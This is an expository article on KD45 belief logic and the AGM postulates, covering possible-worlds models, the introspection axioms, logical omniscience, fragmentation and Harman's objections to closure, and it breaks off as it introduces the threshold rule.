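# KD45 Belief Logic and the AGM Postulates as Models of Rational Belief

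## Belief, idealised agents and the two theories

KD45 belief logic and the AGM postulates are two formal theories of rational belief. KD45 is a modal logic, which here means ordinary logic with one added operator, B, where "Bp" means that the agent believes p. It describes what an ideally rational agent believes at a single time, including what she believes about her own beliefs. It is named after its four axioms (K, D, 4 and 5), under which she believes the logical consequences of her beliefs, her beliefs are consistent, and she has correct beliefs about what she does and does not believe. The AGM postulates, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, describe what such an agent comes to believe when she learns something and what she still believes when she gives something up. Philosophers use both theories to study rationality, and computer scientists and economists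 use related tools for databases, programs and players in games.

### Belief and credence

Both theories deal with all-or-nothing belief. In an example from Lin's *Belief Revision Theory*, Ann is 95% confident that it will rain tomorrow, and she also believes that it will. The 95% is her credence, a degree of belief measured as a probability between 0 and 1, and it could have taken any of infinitely many values. She either has a belief or lacks it. If she lacks the belief that it will rain (p), she may believe that it will stay dry (B¬p in KD45) or have no view (neither Bp nor B¬p). Neither theory has a separate symbol for disbelief, so both treat disbelieving p as believing ¬p, an equation that Lin regards as open to debate.

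A credence carries more information than a yes-or-no belief, but yes-or-no beliefs are easier to reason with. Ann believes that it will rain, and that if it rains the match is off, so she concludes that the match is off. If she reasons with credences instead, her credence in the conclusion may be lower than her credence in either premise. This is one reason it is hard to say how high a credence must be to count as a belief.

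### One set of beliefs, written two ways

The simplest way to represent what someone believes is as a set of sentences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), sentences miss some aspects of belief but are the best general-purpose representation available. One starts with a few atomic sentences and builds others from them using ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then).

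The following example is adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019). Zoe can hear her yard but cannot see it. Let the atomic sentence p be "there is a hen in the yard" and q be "there is a dog in the yard". The hen clucks all the time and the dog never barks. Zoe hears clucking, so she believes p, but she has no view on q. She will go out to feed the hen only if there is no dog.

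Zoe's beliefs also include, in the idealised picture, whatever follows from p. Logicians write Cn(A) for the set of all logical consequences of a set of sentences A, and the operation Cn obeys three conditions:

- Every sentence in A is a consequence of A: A ⊆ Cn(A).
- Adding premises never removes a consequence: if A ⊆ A′, then Cn(A) ⊆ Cn(A′).
- Drawing consequences a second time yields nothing new: Cn(Cn(A)) = Cn(A).

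A belief set K is a set of sentences that contains all its logical consequences, so K = Cn(K). Zoe's belief set is Cn({p}). She may never have thought of the sentence "there is a hen or a dog in the yard" (p ∨ q), but it belongs to K because it follows from p. The philosopher Isaac Levi took this to mean that K contains what a person is committed to believing, which is more than she has in mind.

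Under Cn, adding premises never removes a conclusion, but a person who learns something can lose some of her old conclusions, because the new information may force her to drop a premise. AGM theorists leave Cn as it is and represent that loss in the operations that change one belief set into another.

The other record uses possible worlds, complete ways things could be. Two atomic sentences allow four of them.

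| World | Hen in the yard (p) | Dog in the yard (q) | Do Zoe's beliefs leave it open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | yes | yes | yes |
| w2 | yes | no | yes |
| w3 | no | yes | no |
| w4 | no | no | no |

Zoe believes a sentence when it is true in every world that her beliefs leave open, here w1 and w2. She believes p, which is true in both. Since q is true in w1 and false in w2, she believes neither q nor ¬q.

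The two records agree on every sentence, and the example is small enough to check this by counting. Sentences built from p and q fall into sixteen groups of logical equivalents, one for each set of worlds in which a sentence could be true. Four groups are true in both w1 and w2: those of p, p ∨ q, p ∨ ¬q, and the tautologies, such as q ∨ ¬q. Together they make up exactly K. Another four are false in both worlds, and Zoe believes their negations. She has no opinion on the remaining eight.

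Translation works in either direction. From the open worlds one gets K by collecting the sentences true in all of them, and from K one gets the open worlds by collecting those in which every member of K is true. More beliefs mean fewer open worlds. If a neighbour tells Zoe that there is also a dog out there, and she just adds this to what she believes, her belief set grows from Cn({p}) to Cn({p, q}) while the open worlds shrink to w1 alone. (The match is looser when a language has infinitely many atomic sentences. Someone with no opinions who rules out one single world then gains no belief by it, because a sentence mentions only finitely many atoms and so cannot single out one world.)

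The actual world need not be among the worlds Zoe's beliefs leave open. Suppose the clucking comes from a radio and the yard is empty. Then Zoe is in w4, which her beliefs exclude, and she believes something false. Jaakko Hintikka, among others, uses this possibility to distinguish belief from knowledge formally.

Theorists usually interpret KD45 with worlds, and they give each world its own set of open worlds because what Zoe believes can differ from world to world. This lets them evaluate BBp, "Zoe believes that she believes p". AGM theorists usually work with belief sets in a language without B, so they leave out Zoe's beliefs about her own beliefs. Caie observes in *Doxastic Logic* that AGM models provide no natural way to express what an agent believes about her own policy for changing her mind.

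### Where the theories came from

Medieval logicians worked on the logic of knowledge, and the English philosopher Ralph Strode set out a general system of rules for it in 1387. The modern subject goes back to work by G. H. von Wright in 1951 and above all to Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). Hintikka's central idea was that any attitude such as knowing or believing divides the possible worlds into those that accord with it and those that do not. A person then believes p exactly when p is true in all the worlds that accord with their beliefs.

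Hintikka's logic of belief was probably not KD45. Its closest modern relative is KD4, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on epistemic logic. KD4 lacks axiom 5, under which an agent who does not believe something believes that she does not believe it. Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi used KD45 for belief in 1995, as have many others. The complete self-knowledge that KD45 assumes suits the hyper-rational agents of computer science and game theory, who reason about their own information as fully as logic permits.

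None of this concerned change over time. The study of belief change grew out of two lines of work that met in the 1980s. In computer science, programmers had to update databases without leaving them inconsistent. Jon Doyle built "truth maintenance" systems for this in 1979, and Fagin, Jeffrey Ullman and Vardi introduced priorities among database items in 1983. In philosophy, Levi posed many of the field's lasting problems in the 1970s and supplied much of its formal framework. William Harper's work from the same years was also influential.

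Alchourrón and Makinson came to the subject from law, where they had been studying what happens to a legal code when a legislature repeals part of it. The difficulty they met there also arises for belief. *Normative Change* (Maranhão, Casini and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a regulation containing two rules, that Brasilia is the capital of Brazil and that the federal administration must be located in the capital. Together they entail that the administration must be in Brasilia. The legislature then enacts a rule that places the administration in Rio de Janeiro. The new rule is compatible with each old rule but not with both, so at least one old rule has to go. Logic alone does not determine whether to keep the rule about the capital, the rule about the administration's location, or neither. A person who believes two things and then learns that one of their joint consequences is false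 is in the same position.

Gärdenfors had meanwhile been working on the connection between belief change and conditional sentences, and had formulated general postulates for giving up and revising beliefs. Alchourrón and Makinson had concentrated on one way to remove a sentence from a theory, which is to keep as large a part of the theory as possible that does not entail the sentence. The three combined these approaches in *On the logic of theory change* (1985), which established the AGM model.

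### Fact, idealisation or norm

No human believes all the logical consequences of their beliefs. Whether this counts against the two theories depends on what they are for, and Caie distinguishes three possible purposes.

If a formal model of belief is meant to describe actual believers, it is an empirical or metaphysical hypothesis, and one person who believes p and believes p → q but does not believe q refutes the claim that beliefs are logically closed. Several philosophers have resisted this refutation by arguing from the nature of belief. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis held that to have beliefs at all is, with qualifications, to be in a state that a set of possible worlds can represent. Sydney Shoemaker argued that, in at least some cases, anyone who believes something necessarily also believes that they believe it. Caie considers all such claims controversial and credits Timothy Williamson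 with arguments that seriously challenge the idea that actual people have this kind of access to their own minds.

Caie is more comfortable with the view that the models stipulate an idealisation. The theorist chooses to study agents who are logically omniscient, meaning that they believe every logical truth and every consequence of what they believe. She may also assume that their beliefs are consistent, or that they have full insight into those beliefs. Each choice defines a type of agent, and it seems implausible to Caie that any one type has much greater theoretical importance than the rest. On this view, there is no fact about ideal belief that KD45 could misdescribe. It is therefore no objection that nobody believes every logical truth, and the idealisation can fairly be criticised only for being no use for the purpose at hand.

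The models might instead set a standard for rational belief. Caie compares the Bayesian treatment of credence, in which the probability functions represent all the credences a rational person may have, and whatever these functions have in common is a requirement of rationality. Similarly, the possible-worlds models that satisfy the KD45 axioms could represent all the permissible states of belief, and every sentence true in all those models would state a requirement. A person who violates a requirement would be a counterexample to it only if that person were still rational.

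Caie argues against treating the idealisation as the standard, that is, against working out what Zoe ought to believe by asking what an ideal agent would believe in her place. An ideal agent would, plausibly, believe that she is ideal. Zoe is rational but not ideal, and rationality does not require her to believe that she is ideal. She has forgotten things and made mistakes in reasoning, and she would be foolish to ignore this evidence. So the ideal agent believes something that Zoe need not believe.

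Caie admits that the example is a little facile, and it does depend on a peculiar belief, but the problem is more general. An agent who cannot make arithmetical mistakes has no reason to check her sums, whereas a bookkeeper who stopped checking his would do his job worse. When an ideal agent's attitude is appropriate only because of some other perfection she has, a person without that perfection may do better not to share it.

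Lin finds a related difficulty for theories of belief change. Preservation is the principle that if new information is compatible with everything an agent believes, she should give up none of her beliefs on receiving it. The difficulty arises if Preservation is read as a rule for ordinary people at each moment, so that anyone who violates it now is irrational now. Lin's counterexample is abstract, but Zoe can stand in for the agent. She believes that there is a hen in the yard. She learns that the gate is green, which has nothing to do with hens, but by some lapse she comes to believe that the gate is green and that there is no hen. Later she remembers all this just as someone tells her that it is Tuesday. This new information is compatible with what she now believes, so Preservation requires her to go on believing that there is no hen. Yet if Preservation is a good standard, she should undo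 the lapse and believe again that there is a hen.

The argument against Preservation works because the principle is formal, meaning that it concerns only the logical relations among beliefs and not what an agent remembers about her own mistakes. In Lin's view, every constraint that belief revision theorists have studied is formal in this way, so the argument can be adapted to each of them. The principle could be repaired by exempting anyone who believes she has violated it before, but it would then apply to almost nobody, since most people, if asked, would say they have.

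Belief revision theorists therefore usually adopt a safer reading, which treats the postulates as conditions on perfect rationality. An agent is perfectly rational only if she has never violated them and never would. Zoe's lapse means she falls short of that, whatever she does on Tuesday. Some would defend this reading by arguing that only an ideal agent could have a logically closed belief set. Lin rejects that defence because, on Levi's view, a closed set can also represent an ordinary person's commitments. Lin considers the reading legitimate but thinks someone still has to explain what the perfection of ideal agents has to do with how Zoe should think.

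The principles of the two theories need not all have the same status. As Caie points out, one could hold that rationality requires only that beliefs be logically closed, and still find it worthwhile to study agents who are also consistent and aware of what they do and do not believe. Each axiom and postulate therefore has to be assessed separately. It may describe actual believers, belong to a useful idealisation, state what rationality requires of people like Zoe, or do none of these.

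## The KD45 axioms and their possible-worlds models

In the language of KD45, if p is a sentence, so is Bp. B can therefore apply to sentences that already contain it, as in BBp and B¬Bp ("she believes that she does not believe p"). In the axioms below, p and q stand for any sentences, including those that contain B.

A model for this language consists of a set of possible worlds, a list of the atomic sentences true in each world, and a relation between worlds, accessibility. A world v is accessible from a world w when the agent's beliefs in w leave v open. For short, v is then "open from w". The truth clause for B is:

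Bp is true in w if and only if p is true in every world open from w.

The other connectives work inside a single world. For instance, ¬p is true in w when p is false in w.

BBp is true in w exactly when Bp is true in every world open from w, that is, when p is true in every world open from any of those worlds.

### What holds in every model

The distribution axiom, B(p → q) → (Bp → Bq), holds for every accessibility relation. If p → q and p are both true in every open world, then by modus ponens q is also true in each of them.

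The same goes for the rule of necessitation, by which Bp is provable whenever p is. Provable sentences are true in every world and so in every open one. The rule is much weaker than an axiom p → Bp, which would wrongly imply that Zoe believes a hen is in the yard whenever one is. The rule covers only what logic alone can prove.

With the axiom and the rule one can prove that an agent who believes two things also believes their conjunction:

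1. p → (q → (p ∧ q)) is a tautology.
2. B(p → (q → (p ∧ q))), from line 1 by necessitation.
3. Bp → B(q → (p ∧ q)), from line 2 by distribution.
4. Bp → (Bq → B(p ∧ q)), from line 3 by distribution again.

Similar proofs show that she believes every consequence of her beliefs, which is the logical omniscience that the next section examines.

Line 4 also limits the kind of belief that B can stand for. Aucher (2014), in *Principles of Knowledge, Belief and Conditional Belief*, follows Wolfgang Lenzen in separating weak belief, which is thinking something more probable than not, from strong belief, which is being certain of it. Suppose a prize is in one of three boxes, each equally likely. The chance that it is not in box 1 is two in three, and the same is true of box 2, but the chance that it is in neither is only one in three. Weak belief therefore violates line 4, and Aucher treats KD45 as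 the logic of strong belief. Strong belief is still not knowledge, because a person can be certain and wrong.

### Axioms D, 4 and 5

The remaining axioms are not true in all models. Each is true when accessibility meets a certain condition.

| Axiom | Plain reading | Condition on accessibility |
|---|---|---|
| D: Bp → ¬B¬p | She never believes both p and ¬p. | Serial: from every world, at least one world is open. |
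| 4: Bp → BBp | If she believes p, she believes that she believes it. | Transitive: if v is open from w and u is open from v, then u is open from w. |
| 5: ¬Bp → B¬Bp | If she does not believe p, she believes that she does not believe it. | Euclidean: if v and u are both open from w, then u is open from v. |

For D, suppose that Bp is true in w. By seriality some world v is open from w, and p is true in v. Then ¬p is false in v, so B¬p is false in w. If no world were open from w, the agent would believe every sentence at w, including contradictions, because no sentence would be false in any open world. Given distribution and necessitation, D is equivalent to the simpler principle that the agent does not believe a contradiction.

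For 4, suppose again that Bp is true in w, and take any world v open from w. By transitivity, every world open from v is also open from w, so p is true in all of them. Hence Bp is true in v. Since this holds for every world v open from w, BBp is true in w.

To show that axiom 5 (¬Bp → B¬Bp) holds, suppose that Bp is false in w. Then p is false in some world u accessible from w. If v is any world accessible from w, then by the Euclidean condition u is also accessible from v, so Bp is false in v. Since this is true of every such v, B¬Bp is true in w.

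Each condition is necessary, because if accessibility fails to meet it, some assignment of truth values at the worlds makes the corresponding axiom false. Suppose v is accessible from w and u is accessible from v, but u is not accessible from w. Let p be true everywhere except in u. Then Bp is true in w but false in v, so BBp is false in w and axiom 4 fails. For axiom 5, suppose v and u are both accessible from w, but u is not accessible from v. With the same truth values for p, Bp is false in w but true in v, so B¬Bp is false in w even though ¬Bp is true there.

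### Soundness and completeness

A sentence is provable in KD45 if and only if it is true in every world of every model whose accessibility relation is serial, transitive and Euclidean. The "only if" half is soundness. The arguments above nearly prove it, because the axioms are true in every world of all such models, and modus ponens and necessitation preserve this property.

The "if" half is completeness, which takes more work to prove. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues do so in *Completeness and Complexity*, a chapter of *Reasoning About Knowledge*, by building a single model out of sentences. A set of sentences is consistent if KD45 refutes no finite conjunction of its members, and it is maximal if adding any further sentence would make it inconsistent. Each maximal consistent set is a world in the model. A world V′ is open from V when V′ contains every sentence p for which V contains Bp. The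 sentences true in a world are then exactly its members.

The axioms give this model's accessibility relation the required properties. If V contains Bp, then by axiom 4 it also contains BBp. Every world accessible from V therefore contains Bp, and every world accessible from one of those contains p, so accessibility is transitive. Axioms D and 5 similarly make it serial and Euclidean. If KD45 cannot prove a sentence, the sentence's negation is consistent and so belongs to some maximal consistent set. The sentence is false in that world, so every unprovable sentence has a counterexample. One model in which a principle fails is enough to show that the principle does not follow from the axioms.

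The theorem relates axioms to models, so applying it to believers requires two assumptions, which Caie spells out. If every ideal state of belief fits a model of this kind, then ideal agents satisfy all the axioms. If every model of this kind also fits some ideal state of belief, then the axioms cover everything that ideal agents have in common. Without the second assumption, ideal agents might share features that can't be derived from KD45.

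### One set of open worlds

Single-agent models are simpler than they appear from the three conditions. For any world w, let S be the set of worlds accessible from w.

- S is not empty, because accessibility is serial.
- Every world in S is open from every world in S, itself included, because accessibility is Euclidean.
- No world outside S is open from a world in S. By transitivity it would be open from w, and so it would already be in S.

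The agent therefore has the same open worlds, namely S, in w and in every world of S. Evaluating a sentence in w involves only w and the worlds in S, however many Bs the sentence contains, so we can discard all other worlds. The model then consists of the actual world w, which need not belong to S, and the non-empty set S.

A non-empty set of worlds thus determines what the agent believes. There are 2ⁿ − 1 such sets among n worlds, so the four worlds of Zoe's yard allow fifteen. *Modal logics of almost sure validities in some classes of euclidean and transitive frames* (2024) gives the same number, 2ⁿ − 1, for connected KD45 patterns of accessibility.

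If the clucking comes from a radio and the yard is empty, three worlds are enough: the actual world, w4, and the two that Zoe leaves open, w1 and w2. From each of the three, the open worlds are w1 and w2. As before, p is "there is a hen in the yard" and q is "there is a dog in the yard".

| Sentence | w1 (hen and dog) | w2 (hen, no dog) | w4 (empty, actual) |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | true | true | false |
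| q | true | false | false |
| Bp | true | true | true |
| Bq | false | false | false |
| B¬q | false | false | false |
| B¬Bq | true | true | true |
| Bp → p | true | true | false |

In w4 Zoe wrongly believes that there is a hen, and she has no view on whether there is a dog. She also believes that she does not believe there is a dog, since Bq is false in both open worlds. She has the same beliefs in w1 and w2 as in w4, so she is right about what she believes, and her only mistake is about the yard. Bp → p is false in w4, so by soundness KD45 does not prove it.

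With two agents the reduction fails, because the worlds that one agent leaves open can differ in what the other believes. A group has a common belief that p when everyone in it believes p, everyone believes that everyone believes p, and so on without end. Suppose Zoe believes there is a hen, her neighbour Tom believes there is none, and each thinks their own view is common belief between them. They have no common belief that there is a hen, but they do not commonly believe that they lack one, since Zoe thinks they have one. So axiom 5 fails for their common belief, although it holds for each of them. D and 4 still hold, and Ågotnes (2026), in *Common Belief Revisited*, proved that replacing 5 with two weaker axioms completely characterizes common belief. One of those axioms depends on the number of agents.

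### Why stacked operators collapse

Axioms 4 and 5 add beliefs about beliefs, and together with D they imply that the agent's ordinary beliefs already settle these. For example, BBp is equivalent to Bp. By axiom 4, Bp implies BBp. Conversely, suppose the agent does not believe p. By 5 she believes that she does not believe p, so by D she cannot also believe that she does. BBp therefore implies Bp.

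Likewise, B¬Bp is equivalent to ¬Bp. Axiom 5 states that ¬Bp implies B¬Bp. We prove the converse by contraposition. Suppose the agent believes p. By 4, she believes that she believes p, so by D she does not believe that she doesn't believe p.

Any string of Bs and negations in front of p therefore reduces to one of six forms: p, ¬p, Bp, B¬p, ¬Bp or ¬B¬p. For example, B¬BB¬p becomes B¬B¬p and then ¬B¬p, which means she does not believe that p is false. Sentences that mix levels simplify too. B(p ∨ Bq), for instance, is equivalent to Bp ∨ Bq, because Bq has the same truth value in all the open worlds.

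It follows that a KD45 agent's beliefs in sentences without B determine all her beliefs about her own present beliefs, though not what she would believe if she learned something new. This makes it less surprising that AGM theorists can work with belief sets in a language without B.

### Knowledge and the logic S5

The principle T, which says that whatever an agent knows is true, usually distinguishes knowledge from belief. Replacing D with T in KD45 and reading B as "knows" gives S5, the most common logic of idealised knowledge.

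T corresponds to a reflexive accessibility relation, in which every world is open from itself. If everything she knows in w is true in w, then her knowledge cannot rule w out. A reflexive relation is also serial, so D follows from T. If the relation is Euclidean as well, it is symmetric, because when v is open from w, w is also open from itself, and so w is open from v. It is also transitive. If v is open from w and u is open from v, then w is open from v by symmetry, and the Euclidean condition makes u open from w. S5 therefore does not need 4 as a separate axiom.

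KD45 needs axiom 4 (Bp → BBp) because D and 5 don't imply it. Let v be the only world accessible from w, let v and u each be accessible from both v and u, and let p be true in v and false in u. This relation is serial and Euclidean, so D and 5 hold, but in w the agent believes p without believing that she believes it.

An S5 relation divides the worlds into groups, and the agent cannot tell apart worlds in the same group. If Zoe's hearing gave her knowledge, she could not tell w1 from w2, or w3 from w4, but she could always tell whether there was a hen. For one agent, S5 differs from KD45 only in requiring that the actual world belong to S.

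Axiom 5 is harder to defend for knowledge than for belief. Aucher describes a professor who is certain that a colleague's seminar is on Thursday when it is on Tuesday. She does not know that it is on Thursday, since that is false. If axiom 5 held for her knowledge, she would know that she did not know it, but she thinks she knows it. The example does not count against axiom 5 for belief, because that axiom applies only to what she does not believe, and she does believe that the seminar is on Thursday.

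The two logics also conflict when one agent has both attitudes. It seems plausible that whoever knows p believes p, and that whoever is certain of p believes that she knows p. Suppose an agent is certain of p but does not know it. Then she believes that she knows p. By axiom 5 for knowledge, she also knows that she does not know p, and therefore believes that she does not. Her beliefs contradict each other, which violates D. So certainty would always amount to knowledge, and no one could be certain of a falsehood. Wiebe van der Hoek showed that dropping any one of the four principles involved (D, axiom 5 for knowledge and the two links between knowledge and belief) avoids this result. Aucher judges it most reasonable to drop axiom 5 for knowledge, which leaves KD45 intact as a logic of belief.

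### How KD45 became the standard

Neither the logic of knowledge nor the logic of belief in Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* includes axiom 5. The logic of knowledge is S4, which has T and 4, and the closest modern relative of the logic of belief is KD4. Aucher attributes to Hintikka the principles that whoever knows p believes it, and that whoever believes p knows that she does. Together these imply axiom 4 for belief, because someone who believes p knows that she believes it, and so believes that she believes it.

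D and 4 already explain the absurdity, pointed out by G. E. Moore, of asserting "it is raining, but I do not believe that it is". Someone who believes this believes p and also believes that they do not believe p. By 4, believing p implies believing that one believes p, so they hold two contradictory beliefs about themselves, which D rules out. In *Moore's Paradox and the Logic of Belief*, Páez argues that Hintikka's system is nevertheless too strong and proposes a weaker one.

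A model with two worlds, w and v, shows what axiom 5 adds to KD4. Each world is accessible from itself, v is also accessible from w, and p is true only in v. The relation is serial and transitive but not Euclidean. In w, the agent does not believe p, but she considers v possible, and in v she does believe p. So a KD4 agent can lack a belief and be unsure whether she has it, which axiom 5 rules out.

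Computer scientists had their own reasons for wanting 5 without T. In the 1980s Hector Levesque used KD45 for knowledge bases, the stores of information that programs reason from, because what people enter into them may be false. Fagin and Halpern adopted it in 1988 for agents whose beliefs may be false. KD45 is also easier to compute with than some other modal logics. Richard Ladner proved in 1977 that testing whether an S5 sentence can be true is NP-complete, as it is for ordinary propositional logic. For S4, which lacks 5, the test is PSPACE-complete, which most researchers expect to be harder. With one agent, the test for KD45 is also NP-complete, because its models are as small as those of S5.

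In the 1990s, contributions from computer scientists and game theorists turned the formal study of knowledge and belief into a flourishing field (Pacuit 2012). *Axioms for Knowledge and Belief* (1994), a short guide from research on software agents, describes KD45 as a common choice for idealised belief. It also reports the general view that 4 is a more reasonable demand than 5 on reasoners with limited resources. Even so, Aucher reports that all the theories of rational agency developed in artificial intelligence use KD45 as their logic of belief. Ågotnes notes that it is still the most commonly used model of belief.

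## Closure and consistency: must a rational agent believe every consequence of her beliefs?

Both theories assume that an ideal agent's beliefs are consistent and closed under logical consequence. AGM theorists include closure in the definition of a belief set, K = Cn(K). For KD45, *Moore's Paradox, Introspection and Doxastic Logic* (Rieger 2015) gives a short proof that if an agent believes p, and q follows from p, then she also believes q.

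1. p → q is provable, because q follows from p.
2. B(p → q), from line 1 by necessitation.
3. Bp → Bq, from line 2 by distribution.
4. Bq, from line 3 and Bp.

If q follows only from several of her beliefs together, the same proof applies to their conjunction, which she also believes. Logical truths follow from anything, so she believes all of them too. This property is called logical omniscience. The proof uses only distribution and necessitation, so anyone who wants to avoid the result must drop one of those or read B as something other than ordinary belief.

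Closure also makes inconsistency more damaging. A contradiction entails every sentence, so an agent with closed beliefs who believes both p and ¬p believes everything, and her beliefs can no longer guide her choice between actions. Axiom D (Bp → ¬B¬p) rules this out.

### Why no finite reasoner is omniscient

The trouble with requiring an agent to believe every consequence of her beliefs is that many consequences are not obvious. Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, note that first-year students can accept the Peano axioms of arithmetic without believing Fermat's Last Theorem, although the axioms plausibly entail it. The number of consequences is not the obstacle. Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, points out that people implicitly believe endlessly many sums, such as 10,001 + 1 = 10,002, because these obviously follow from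 what they believe explicitly.

A tireless computer would also fall short. Testing whether a sentence of propositional logic is a tautology is coNP-complete. Nobody has found a method that does it in polynomial time, and such a method would show that P = NP. For logic with "every" and "some", Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm gives the right answer in all cases.

Even if we require only that an agent believe the obvious consequences of her beliefs, she must still believe the distant ones, because a long proof is a chain of obvious steps. If she believes the first line, and always believes whatever obviously follows from something she believes, she believes the last line. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, make this argument about credences. If credence never falls from one line to the next, it is no lower at the end than at the start.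 They don't want to drop the requirement altogether, though, since it would be irrational to be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny.

### Idealisation and commitment

Rieger accepts the idealisation, saying that someone who disbelieves a very long tautology has sinned against rationality, but pardonably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends closed belief sets as unrealistic but useful because they simplify the logic. That is good enough for working out what Zoe should conclude from the clucking, but not when the reasoning itself is in question. In an example of Elga and Rayo's, Moriarty will explode a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem in the next few seconds, and the answer is on a note within Watson's reach. Watson may surely look. An omniscient agent already knows the answer, so even the slight effort of looking would be wasted for her,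 but Watson would be foolish to copy her.

Levi keeps closure by applying it to a person's commitments. Levi (1999), in *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?*, allows that failures of memory, limited computing capacity and emotional disturbance stop people from living up to their commitments. They still have those commitments and are obliged to take steps to do better. Olsson (2006), in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*, gives the example of a woman who believes that Nancy is south of Hamburg and learns from a map that Helsinki is north of Hamburg. She is then committed to believing that Nancy is south of Helsinki, even before she notices. Noticing improves her performance without changing her commitments. Levi's theory covers only the change in her commitments, which happened when she read the map.

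Treating closure as a commitment explains what is wrong with accepting premises and denying their conclusion, without crediting anyone with superhuman powers. Skovgaard Olsen's *Logical Omniscience and Acknowledged vs. Consequential Commitments* applies this idea to conversation. A speaker asserts that Berlin is north of Behrendorf and that Copenhagen is south of Behrendorf. A listener may object that Berlin would then be north of Copenhagen, which is false. If the speaker accepts the objection as fair, he treats closure as a norm that binds him, even if he would never have drawn the consequence himself.

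Olsson worries that a theory of commitments is empty unless taking on a commitment makes a person at least somewhat more likely to have the belief. Even if it does, K may not explain Zoe's decision whether to feed the hen, because she decides on the basis of what she actually thinks, and on Levi's reading K may contain a great deal that has never crossed her mind.

### A mind in fragments

On Stalnaker's account, as Bjerring and Tang present it, closure follows from what belief is. A person believes p when she is in a state that, under optimal conditions, she would be in only if p were true, and would be in because p, or something that entails p, was true. If p entails q, then q is true whenever p is, so the same state is also a belief in q, with no further mental step.

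Stalnaker must then explain why people seem to miss so many consequences of their beliefs. When someone seems not to believe a logical truth, he holds that she is ignorant about words, because she does not realise that the sentence expresses a truth. He saw that this was not enough, because he knew that each axiom of a certain logical system expresses a truth and that its rules lead only from truths to truths. If his knowledge were closed under consequence, he would also have known that every theorem of the system expresses a truth, and he did not. So he added that a mind can be in several belief states at once, which guide it in different situations.

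Lewis writes in *Logic for Equivocators* that he used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. His beliefs about the two directions belonged to different fragments of his mind, and the belief that they were parallel belonged to both. No fragment contained all three, so he never believed their conjunction. Once he put the three beliefs together, he concluded that both ran northeast–southwest.

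Each fragment has its own non-empty set of open worlds, and Lewis believes p if p is true throughout at least one of these sets. If p entails q, then q is true throughout that set too, so Lewis also believes q. But p may be true throughout one set and q throughout another, while p ∧ q is true throughout neither. KD45 can still describe each fragment, but his beliefs as a whole are no longer closed under conjunction.

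Elga and Rayo use the idea to explain failures of recall. Two people who know the word "dreamt" try to complete a six-letter word ending in MT, and only one succeeds. Elga and Rayo represent a person by a table that lists which information she can use in which circumstances.

Bjerring and Tang object that omniscience returns within each fragment. If a fragment contains some premises and the few simple rules needed to derive a theorem from them, it contains the theorem, however long the derivation. So a student who does not believe the theorem can never have had the premises and rules together in one fragment, which is implausible if she is sitting at her desk trying to prove it. Schwarz similarly objects in *Logical omniscience* that people can often combine two or three facts and act on the result but not seven or eight, as when a poor chess player overlooks a checkmate two moves away. He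 knows of no fragmentation model that explains the difference. Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, doubts that "fragments", as philosophers commonly use the word, refers to anything psychological. Fragmentation fits the Nassau Street case, where the beliefs came up on different occasions, much better than it fits long proofs.

### Harman's objection

Harman's case against closure starts from the difference between reasoning and proof. Reasoning is a way of changing one's view, and it can remove beliefs as well as add them. Suppose Ann believes that it will rain, and that if it rains the match is off. It rains, and she sees the players walk onto the pitch. She should give up the conditional rather than conclude that the match is off.

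Harman adds that even harmless consequences are often not worth believing. Memory is finite, and it would be irrational to fill it with trivialities. *In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota 2022) traces this principle of clutter avoidance to the thought that people should use limited cognitive resources wisely. Finally, a person who discovers that her beliefs are inconsistent may lack the time or ability to find which belief is at fault. Harman thinks she should sometimes put up with the inconsistency and try to keep it isolated, and he recommends this to most ordinary people faced with paradoxical arguments.

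Ann's change of mind is compatible with the distribution axiom, B(p → q) → (Bp → Bq). The axiom excludes only believing both premises without believing the conclusion, and she can avoid that by dropping a premise. The clutter argument counts against closure for explicit beliefs, but Harman himself says that implicit beliefs take up no room. His advice to tolerate inconsistency is the serious challenge because it conflicts with both closure and consistency. If Ann kept the inconsistent beliefs and drew every consequence, she would believe everything.

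A case that Skovgaard Olsen takes from the philosopher Hartry Field supports Harman. Before Giuseppe Peano constructed a continuous function that maps a line segment onto a whole square, any rational person would have thought that no such function could exist. That belief was perfectly reasonable even though it was inconsistent with mathematics.

Instead of closure, Harman proposes that a reasoner balance two aims, changing her view no more than she has reason to and making it more coherent, mainly by explaining more. On this view, inconsistency is an extreme form of incoherence, and she may accept some of it when removing it would require her to give up too many other beliefs.

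### Explicit belief

Fagin and Halpern proposed a formal repair in 1988. They kept the possible-worlds clause for B, read B as implicit belief, and added to each world a set of sentences of which the agent is aware. Write Ap for "she is aware of p". She explicitly believes p, written Ep, when she both implicitly believes it and is aware of it:

Ep if and only if Bp ∧ Ap.

If the possibility of a dog has never occurred to Zoe, she implicitly believes "there is a hen or a dog in the yard" but does not explicitly believe it. Likewise, Ep and E(p → q) yield Eq only if she is aware of q. (AGM theorists have a comparable device in belief bases, sets of sentences that need not contain their own consequences.)

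The repair gives up closure for explicit beliefs but keeps them consistent. Every explicit belief is also an implicit one, and implicit beliefs in KD45 are consistent, so the model cannot represent Lewis's old, inconsistent beliefs about Nassau Street. If any set of sentences can be the awareness set, the model also allows Zoe to explicitly believe "there is a hen and a dog" without explicitly believing "there is a hen". A modeller can exclude this by requiring that anyone aware of a sentence is aware of its parts. But q is a part of p → q, so her explicit beliefs are then closed under modus ponens again. She can still fail to explicitly believe a logical truth if she is unaware of it.

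### The threshold rule and the lottery

All these difficulties come from the limits of actual reasoners, but closure faces another that would affect even a reasoner with no limits. It arises from the natural idea that to believe something is to be confident enough of it. In a precise version of this idea, called the threshold rule or the Lockean rule (after John Locke), an agent believes p if and only if her credence in p is at least some fixed number.

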